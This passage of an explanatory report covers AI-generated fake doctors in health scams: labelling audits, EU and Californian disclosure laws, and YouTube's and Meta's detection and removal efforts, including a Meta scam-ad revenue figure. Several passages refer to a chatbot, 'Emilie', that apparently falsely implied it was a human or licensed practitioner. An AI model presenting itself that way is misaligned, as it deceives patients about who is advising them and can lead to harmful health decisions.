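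LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed all of one AI company's files and still scored 67%, so each AI company probably supplied about a third of the test material. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which tools Indicator chose. On LinkedIn, a scammer's files would almost certainly have been labeled if they came from OpenAI's generator, but almost never if they came from Meta's. If a third of the Instagram images came from Meta's tool, Instagram missed more than half of them, even though Meta owns Instagram.

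Indicator reports that every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of AI-generated content in March than in October. Google had begun to attach credentials more consistently, so some of the improvement is real. But the two samples differ in size and in the tools that produced them, and a different mix of tools could change a platform's score even if the platform did nothing, so Pinterest's rise from 55% to 67% is not a reliable measure of its progress.

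Both audits probably overstate how often platforms label fake doctors. Indicator used well-known tools and made no attempt to hide where the files came from, but a scammer can remove the metadata in seconds. Neither audit covers YouTube's automatic labelling of AI videos, which began in May 2026 and should catch some uploaders who don't declare their use of AI. Scammers can delete many of the marks this system might look for in a file, and any detection software it uses will make mistakes.

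### What viewers make of provenance

A correct label or record helps only if it changes what viewers think. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a simulated social media feed with provenance information. The information often made participants trust deceptive pictures less, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined several images into one.

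It also led some participants to stop believing honest pictures when the record was incomplete or invalid. If a hospital signs its videos, a technical fault could therefore make a genuine one look less trustworthy than if the hospital had never signed it. An app should probably show a missing record as neutral and warn only about a mismatched hash, though even a mismatch can have an innocent cause.

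The Washington Post also cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage in which AI labels effectively informed people that content was fake. But people can know that content is fake without rejecting its medical claims, as the experiments on warnings showed. Some of the fake doctors that Maldita.es found had large audiences despite having an AI label. Viewers may have missed the label, or they may have assumed that a real doctor wrote the script, which "Altered or synthetic content" does not rule out.

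Patchy labelling might even make unlabelled fakes more convincing, because someone who has seen labels on many AI videos could reasonably assume that a video without one is real. Maurice Jakesch, a social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in Indicator's March report that inconsistent labels may have unexpected effects on trust, but neither audit tested this.

### Labelling duties in December 2026

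Until recently companies labelled AI content voluntarily. The European Union and California now require some of it by law.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU: label deepfakes | Those who use AI to make them, mainly businesses | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: add machine-readable marks to AI output | Companies whose AI systems entered the market from 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
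| EU: add the same marks | Companies whose systems were already on the market | 2 December 2026, after a four-month delay |
| California: add hidden marks and offer a free checking tool | AI companies | August 2026, revised on 30 September |
| California: detect, display and preserve provenance records | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | 1 January 2027 |
| California: duties for capture devices | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | 1 January 2028 |

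The EU duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, and all three now apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that chatbots must tell users they are not human, which would matter for a character like Emilie. A package of amendments gave older systems the extra four months. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the marking rule at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

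The same package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but those rules are not labelling duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice on AI transparency is voluntary, but companies must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign it.

Article 50 has several gaps in its coverage of fake doctors. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to label material made before 2 August 2026. Maldita.es finished collecting fake-doctor videos from YouTube in July, so the labelling duty doesn't apply to any of them.

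The Act also defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. That plainly covers a copy of Shaw. An invented doctor resembles no existing person, so a seller could argue that the duty to label does not apply. A regulator might answer that the video falsely depicts a real hospital or consultation, but that argument is less certain.

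Marks that only software can read don't help a patient directly. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and points out that a company can fully obey the marking rule even if someone who receives an image in a group chat never learns that AI made it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require platforms to turn the hidden mark into a visible label.

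California will require something close to that from January. Under its platform law, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), large platforms must show clearly whether a file's provenance record identifies it as AI-generated or as a camera recording. They must let users inspect the record and, where technically feasible, must not knowingly strip it. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the credentials, so the law requires a real change in practice. Platforms do not have to display personal information, however, so viewers may not see the name of a doctor who signs her own videos.

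California's other law, SB 1000, took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September. It removed an exemption for AI systems with a million or fewer monthly users. This matters because an impostor can easily choose a small system. The law also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists what the hidden mark must still include, such as the company's name, the system's version and the time of creation. Minor changes such as cropping or removing background noise don't count as AI alteration, so a real doctor can clean up a recording without it being marked.

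The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court found one violation a day, a company would owe about $1.8 million for a full year, a small sum for the largest platforms. The two sets of rules are aligned, according to the chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules, quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. One hidden mark should therefore satisfy both in most cases, and the larger European fine may give companies more reason to add it.

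Another Californian law, SB 1050, covers invented doctors in adverts. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that an advert must clearly disclose a prominent "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-generated human who is not recognisable as any real person. Unlike a similar law in New York, it includes audio-only adverts. The governor signed it in September despite objections from the advertising industry, which said it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost, *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads*, 2026). The burden on an honest advertiser looks modest, since a line of text would do. The law probably would not cover an invented doctor who earns money from views and advertises no product.

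All of these rules are hardest to enforce against anonymous operators. Maria Dymitruk, a Polish lawyer quoted in Polskie Radio's *AI ‘doctors’ push cancer cures, anti-vaccine claims to older Poles, researchers warn* (2026), says the EU's duty to label deepfakes applies mainly to businesses and not to private individuals. She expects companies to label their AI adverts too often while most deceptive deepfakes stay unlabelled. Someone who runs a fake-doctor channel for profit would struggle to argue that it is a private activity, but a regulator would first have to identify them.

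## Platform removal and the law

A labeled video of a fake doctor stays online, and a patient who misses the label sees the same video as if it had none. Removing the video would protect that patient better, but someone first has to find it and show that it breaks a rule, and the operator can then upload it again from a new account.

### What the rules forbid

YouTube forbids channels that pose as a real person, but its rule on invented experts restricts only their income, so those channels may stay online. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), a channel can't earn money from AI content that "presents itself as a human expert" and advises viewers on health, law, finance or politics. YouTube's examples include an AI doctor who recommends wellness remedies.

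TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) says the changes took effect on 16 July 2026, but Tubefilter reports that YouTube had only reworded an existing rule. If so, YouTube wasn't enforcing that rule well, because many of the fake-doctor channels in the Spanish study were earning advertising revenue. Operators who sell ebooks or capsules also lose little when YouTube stops paying them.

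Meta's wording is broader. Maldita.es quotes a rule against any "deceptive representation of identity to deceive or confuse", which could cover a doctor who doesn't exist. Even so, Meta's rules have missed some obvious frauds. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters published in a series of articles in late 2025, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules and that the others violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

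### Checks on advertisers

Platforms have more control over adverts than over ordinary videos, because an advertiser has to submit each advert and agree to pay before anyone sees it. Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to the Reuters documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. If it suspects an advertiser but the estimate is lower, it charges that advertiser more in the auctions that decide which adverts people see.

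The choice of threshold reflects a view about which mistakes matter more. Suppose the software's estimates are accurate and it gives 20 advertisers a 95% chance of being fraudsters. Banning them all stops 19 fraudsters and hurts one honest business. If it gives 20 advertisers a 90% chance, 18 are fraudsters, but Meta lets all 20 continue at a higher price. Someone defrauded by one of those 18 might well prefer a lower threshold.

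Higher prices should make some scams unprofitable, but Meta also earns more from each scam advert that still runs. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters the higher prices were meant to reduce scam advertising. He said tests showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in advertising revenue.

Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, according to a 2024 document, while some large advertisers, known as "High Value Accounts," could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

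### What Meta earns from scam adverts

Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and fraudulent investments. The documents don't show how much came from fake doctors. Every six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from scam adverts that carried a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or a public figure. According to one document, this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

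Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he declined to provide a newer figure. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from these adverts from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Its revenue that year was $200.97 billion (Jones, 2026, *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video*). Because the company was growing so quickly, a 7.3% share for the whole year would still have been about $14.7 billion, only 8% less than the $16 billion projected for 2024.

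The documents also suggest that Meta can remove far more scam advertising when it tries. In 2024 it set up a team to tackle fraudulent and banned adverts from China. Their share of Meta's Chinese revenue fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and let new Chinese advertising agencies join, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

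According to another document, staff who vetted suspicious advertisers in early 2025 could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit. Even as a rough guide, it would have discouraged staff from banning a large advertiser on strong but incomplete evidence.

Meta could check an advert in which a named doctor recommends a medicine without using a fraud score. It could ask the advertiser for the doctor's signed consent, as Kilo now requires of its own companies, and confirm that consent with the doctor before running the advert.

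### How YouTube searches for a face

YouTube's likeness detection looks for enrolled people in videos that AI may have made or altered. According to YouTube's help page, an adult who owns or manages a channel enrolls by submitting a government identity document and a short video selfie. YouTube uses the selfie and pictures from the person's own videos to make a template, a mathematical description of the face. Verification can take five days. Software then checks each newly uploaded video once and lists possible matches for the person to review.

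A person whose likeness is matched in a YouTube video can ask YouTube to remove it, make a copyright complaint if it reuses their own footage, or leave it online. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, reports that since August 2026 a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block the video completely. Labelling the video as AI-generated is not a defence. The claim doesn't count as a strike against the channel, so an operator could lose many videos and still keep the channel, unless YouTube closed it under another rule.

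YouTube first opened the tool in October 2025, only to members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. It added a small group of officials, political candidates and journalists in March 2026. In April, it extended access to celebrities who had no channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). Since May, any adult with a channel has been able to enrol in the countries where the tool is available.

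To enrol, a doctor needs a channel or a manager's role on one, but doesn't need to be famous. Several people can enrol through the same channel, so hospitals could help their doctors by adding them as managers of the hospital's channel.

Likeness detection doesn't scan older videos, so a doctor who enrols after discovering a fake still has to report it by hand. It also works only on faces, so someone could avoid a match by playing a clone of the nutrition scientist Christopher Gardner's voice over pictures of vegetables. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reported in October that YouTube planned to extend detection to speaking voices later in the year. On 4 December YouTube announced detection of singing voices for musicians (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*), but that won't help scientists.

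YouTube has not published figures showing how many fakes the tool finds or misses. YouTube vice president Amjad Hanif told Axios in March 2026 that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal, and that most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". This may be true of entertainers, whose fans often make harmless clips of them, but it is weak evidence about doctors, whose likenesses are more likely to be used to sell supplements.

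### How Meta searches for a face

Meta's system requires less work from the people it protects. When the company tested facial matching in 2024, it began enrolling public figures automatically and told them they could opt out, according to its *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024). Meta now says it obtains consent where required.

Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* explains that software creates a numerical description of a person's face from their Facebook and Instagram photos and compares it with faces in adverts and other content that may be a scam. If the faces match, Meta checks whether someone is misusing the person's image and, if so, removes the content. The comparison doesn't depend on detecting AI, so it can also catch an advert that uses an ordinary photograph.

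Meta may never run the facial check on an advert that arouses no suspicion, and it has nothing to compare the advert with if a doctor has no photos on its platforms. The system also concentrates on public figures. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* puts the number enrolled at more than 500,000, so most of the world's doctors are not covered.

Social Media Today reports that in Meta's own tests, facial matching more than doubled the number of celebrity scam adverts the company detected and removed. That is encouraging, but Meta does not say how many it still missed. If it had previously caught 10% of them, doubling that would leave 80% online.

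Meta also says user reports of such adverts fell by 22%. This is weaker evidence because people may stop reporting when reports don't work. In 2023 Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged users, according to the Reuters documents.

Neither YouTube's system nor Meta's helps against invented doctors. *Fake surgeons target those in pain with Facebook ads* (Driver) describes a non-existent Auckland surgeon whom advertisers credited with inventing a device for joint pain. A month later, *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment* (Summers) reported dozens of Facebook adverts in which AI-generated medical professionals promoted an antifungal pen. To stop these adverts, Meta would have had to question the product or the supposed doctors' qualifications.

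### John Mearsheimer and 43 channels

Automatic detection did not help John Mearsheimer, an international relations scholar at the University of Chicago. eNCA's *Whack-a-mole* (February 2026), an AFP report, describes how his office identified 43 YouTube channels that carried deepfakes of him. One fake, which also appeared on TikTok, showed him discussing a dispute between Japan and China. Another, with a Mandarin voiceover for Chinese viewers, made him appear to say that American influence in Asia was weakening.

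YouTube let John Mearsheimer's office report a whole channel only if his name or image appeared in its title, description or profile picture. His staff therefore had to file a separate request for every deepfake, and the office had to assign an employee to the work. New channels kept appearing, some with his name slightly misspelled, such as "Jhon Mearsheimer".

After months of correspondence, YouTube closed 41 of the 43 channels that Mearsheimer's office had found. Many of the videos had already reached a large audience by then, and the office may have missed other channels. Mearsheimer said the biggest problem was that YouTube did not prevent new ones. The company replied that it enforced its policies "consistently" for all creators.

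Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, told AFP that his office also struggled to find fakes and often noticed them only after they had been online for some time. He started his own YouTube channel in response, and Mearsheimer planned to do the same.

The facial-matching tool would have found fakes that used the name "Jhon Mearsheimer" as easily as those that spelled it correctly. But when most of these fakes appeared, the tool was open only to creators in the Partner Program, and Mearsheimer did not yet have a channel. He could use it now for new uploads, but it would not have spared his staff the work on hundreds of videos already online.

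### Divya Perumal and an advert with no address

Divya Perumal, the Auckland eye specialist, was trying to get a single paid advert removed. A member of the public had sent her a link to it in early May 2026. The advert looked like a news report in which a deepfake of Mike McRoberts, a well-known New Zealand journalist, interviewed a deepfake of Perumal about her supposed invention.

Meta's reporting form required a Facebook web address, but the advert didn't have one she could enter. People who clicked on it went straight to an outside website. "I'm not able to register it as a scam," she told NBR, although Facebook was showing the advert.

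Jones reports that the advert was a "dark ad", which is shown to the people an advertiser targets but not on a public page. Perumal suspected that the advertiser had targeted elderly New Zealanders with eye disease. A doctor outside the target group may never see such an advert and has to rely on patients or colleagues for evidence.

Perumal filed a police report and contacted Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation. She also reported the seller's website to its host and to Google's service that warns people about dangerous sites. Two professional organisations supported her, and one of them alerted eye specialists in Australia and New Zealand. None of this got Meta to remove the advert.

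Patients were already asking Perumal's clinic how to buy the product. One elderly woman with end-stage glaucoma tried to order it, but her bank refused the payment. Banks also blocked other patients' payments. The seller then asked patients to send their card details, claimed to have reserved the product for them and urged them to buy it within a limited time. By June, Perumal knew of no patient who had managed to buy and use it.

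The banks therefore protected her patients better than Meta's reporting form did. Westpac (2026), a bank in New Zealand, complained that it was "much faster and easier" to publish a fake advert than to get it removed. It said 64% of the scam cases it had handled so far that year began on social media, up from 57% a year earlier. The bank has a reason to blame the platforms, and its figures cover every kind of scam, but unlike most researchers, it can see where its customers' money was going.

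Perumal wants a reporting tool for medical professionals. It would be simpler, and would help other victims too, if Meta accepted a screenshot and the address of the seller's website in place of a Facebook link. Meta could then search its own records for adverts that led to that site.

### Slow reviews, returning fakes and wrongful removal

A report may fail even if it fits the platform's reporting form. The filmmaker Dylan Reeve reported hundreds of scam adverts to Meta and typically received an automated reply about six and a half days later, according to The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site. A week-long campaign could be nearly over by then.

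In 2024, scammers used deepfakes of Karl Kruszelnicki, an Australian science broadcaster known as Dr Karl, to sell health pills. ABC's *Scammers are using a fake, AI-generated Dr Karl to sell health pills* (2024) reports that Meta told users who complained that the adverts did not break its rules. Meta removed them after ABC asked about them, but new versions appeared within days. TikTok's reversal over David Taylor-Robinson was similar.

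These examples may make platforms look less responsive than they usually are, because journalists have less reason to report a complaint that worked the first time. But they show that an ordinary complaint can fail even when the platform later agrees that the content broke its rules.

Stricter enforcement would cause more wrongful removals. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, and that human creators who don't show their faces say the crackdown penalises them too. A nurse who narrates educational slides with a synthetic voice could easily resemble an anonymous content farm. Asking her privately for proof of her licence would be fairer than deleting her channel for its style.

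Likeness claims could also help a powerful scientist silence a critic. YouTube says in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that it protects parody and satire, including when they criticise influential people. An uploader can dispute a claim by arguing that the person consented, that the video is parody or in the public interest, that it does not use AI, or that it shows someone else. But YouTube has not announced how long reviews take or how many disputes succeed (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). A news video restored after two weeks may have lost most of its audience.

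Parody is a weak defence for most supplement adverts, because they work only if the customer believes the doctor is serious. Parody matters more for a satirical deepfake of a health minister or a political scholar such as Mearsheimer. A platform should ask whether a reasonable viewer would recognise the joke. This requires human judgment, which is one reason to avoid fully automatic removal.

### European law

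Under the DSA, the EU law behind X's fine, anyone can report illegal content. Platforms must handle reports in a timely and careful way, but the law sets no general deadline. National regulators can also approve "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must treat as a priority. A medical council or patients' group with the right expertise could apply, so that a doctor would not have to wait in the ordinary queue.

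A platform is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it learns of the material and fails to act promptly. It has no general duty to monitor everything its users post. When it removes something, it must give reasons and let the uploader complain, which offers some protection against mistaken removals.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, including risks to public health and consumers, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The European Commission can fine platforms that don't comply up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

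Meta therefore had to reduce the risk that its advertising system would spread illegal material, but it did not have to check that every Kilo advert was legal before showing it. Thousands of adverts quoting the same invented endocrinologist could be useful evidence that its measures were inadequate, but only a regulator or court can decide whether Meta broke the law. That may take a long time, as the Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and imposed the fine almost two years later.

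The DSA largely leaves other laws to define what is illegal. Maldita.es explains that Article 403 of Spain's Penal Code makes it a crime for anyone without the necessary qualification to perform acts reserved for doctors. People who also publicly claim to be doctors face a heavier penalty of six months to two years in prison.

Prosecutors would have to identify the operator and show that the videos amounted to medical practice. General advice about drinking lemon juice may be harder to prosecute than a private consultation. The operator could also argue that only the avatar claimed to be a doctor, though a court might reasonably treat the avatar as the operator's disguise.

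Spain also bans adverts for products with supposed health benefits that use testimonials from health professionals. This ban is easier to apply because the regulator doesn't need to prove that the doctor is fake. An advert would break the rule whether it used a copied surgeon, an invented cardiologist or a real doctor paid for an endorsement. The ban doesn't cover videos that give false advice without advertising a product.

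In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a bill that would use copyright law to let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or other personal characteristics shared without their consent. The protection would last for 50 years after death, which could help the family of someone like Michael Mosley. The bill includes exceptions for parody and satire, and it would not cover invented doctors.

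### American law

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from most lawsuits over material that other people provide, including many adverts. Supporters argue that platforms would otherwise delete any lawful post that someone complained about. But a patient who buys a useless cream after seeing a deepfake usually has to sue the seller, who may be anonymous and abroad.

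Section 230's protection has exceptions, including one for intellectual property law. Many states let people sue over the commercial use of their name or likeness, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether those claims fit the exception. Whether a doctor whose likeness was copied can sue the platform may therefore depend on where the case is heard. Section 230 also applies poorly to a chatbot such as Emilie, because Character.AI's own software produced its words.

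Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't cover non-intimate deepfakes, such as a video of a doctor selling capsules. The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over digital copies of a person's face and voice, and would require platforms to act quickly on removal requests. YouTube supports the bill, which Rijo still described as a proposal in November 2026.

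Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms that falsely imply a licensed person is providing care or advice. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce the law without waiting for a patient to suffer harm. It could apply to Emilie's claims, and perhaps to a product marketed as an AI doctor. It is less clear that the law would cover an invented doctor in an ordinary supplement advert, because the AI made the picture but doesn't provide the service.

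| Law | Who can act | Against whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA reporting rules | Anyone can report, and regulators can enforce | Online platforms | No general fixed deadline |
| DSA risk duties | European Commission | The largest platforms | Investigations can take years |
| Spain's Article 403 | Police and prosecutors | People posing as doctors | At the speed of a criminal case |
| Denmark's 2025 proposal | The person imitated, or their heirs | Whoever shares the imitation | After a request, with no fixed number of hours |
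| TAKE IT DOWN Act | The person shown can request removal | Platforms hosting intimate images | 48 hours |
| California's AB 489 | Professional licensing boards | AI developers and deployers | No fixed deadline for removal |
| California's likeness law | The person copied | Advertisers and others who used the likeness | At the speed of a lawsuit, or sooner with an urgent court order |

California's older likeness law lets a doctor who has been impersonated claim $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the misuse. Suing could be worthwhile against a known supplement company, but $750 would hardly pay for a lawyer to identify an anonymous one.

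Courts can sometimes make platforms remove impersonations and help identify who posted them. According to SmarterArticles, the Delhi High Court permanently barred social media accounts in October 2026 from using deepfakes of Devi Shetty, a heart surgeon, to sell false cures. An earlier order had required Meta and Google to remove the videos and disclose details of the accounts behind them. Those details may be false, but payment records could still lead investigators to the seller.

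Platforms can also sue. Engadget reports that Meta has sued advertisers in Brazil and China over scams that used celebrities' images. A platform with access to advertisers' accounts and payments is much better placed to sue than a doctor who has only a screenshot.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

The AMA's proposed ban on impersonating physicians is one of seven principles in a non-binding framework it published in April 2026 for lawmakers, hospitals and technology companies.

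| Principle | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Protected identity | Hospitals and vendors must not treat a doctor's face, voice or name as an asset they own |
| No deceptive impersonation | A ban on using a doctor's identity without consent to mislead patients |
| Specific consent | Doctors must agree separately to AI uses and be able to withdraw consent |
| Clear labels | AI content showing a doctor must have a visible label and a watermark |
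| Shared responsibility | Platforms, hospitals and AI companies must help prevent misuse |
| Enforcement | A federal agency must be able to investigate and seek penalties |
| Little extra work | Doctors must not have to monitor the internet for copies of themselves |

The AMA also applies the consent principle to advertisers and digital health companies, saying they should have to verify a doctor's permission before using the doctor's identity to market a health product. This would have required Perumal's impersonators to produce permission they couldn't have obtained honestly. But the duty falls on the advertiser, and a fraudster will ignore it. Requiring Meta to see the permission before accepting the advert would be more effective.

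The framework calls for rapid removal and "defined timelines" but doesn't specify how many hours a platform should have. A law would need to be more specific, perhaps with a shorter deadline for a paid advert that tells patients to stop taking a medicine. The law should also give the person who posted the content a quick way to appeal.

One of the shared safeguards is a ban on AI-generated content that uses health professionals' titles. The ban would cover invented doctors, who fall outside most likeness laws. But as written, it could also stop a hospital from using its own surgeon's title on an AI avatar that the surgeon had approved. Lawmakers could avoid this by allowing a title when a named, licensed doctor has consented and taken responsibility for the advice.

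YouTube's tool falls short of the AMA's last principle because a doctor has to enrol and then review every match. Meta's automatic enrolment comes closer but covers mainly public figures. If platforms allowed it, a medical council could enrol doctors who agree to this when they renew their licences, and hospital staff could review the matches.

The AMA also wants the federal agency to publish an annual report on impersonation incidents, how well platforms remove fakes and what enforcement followed. For doctors who are impersonated, the most useful figures would be the time from the first complaint to removal and how many people saw the fake in that time. The agency would also need to count fakes that returned under another account. Otherwise, a platform that removed the same advert 50 times could look more successful than one that stopped the advertiser on the first day.
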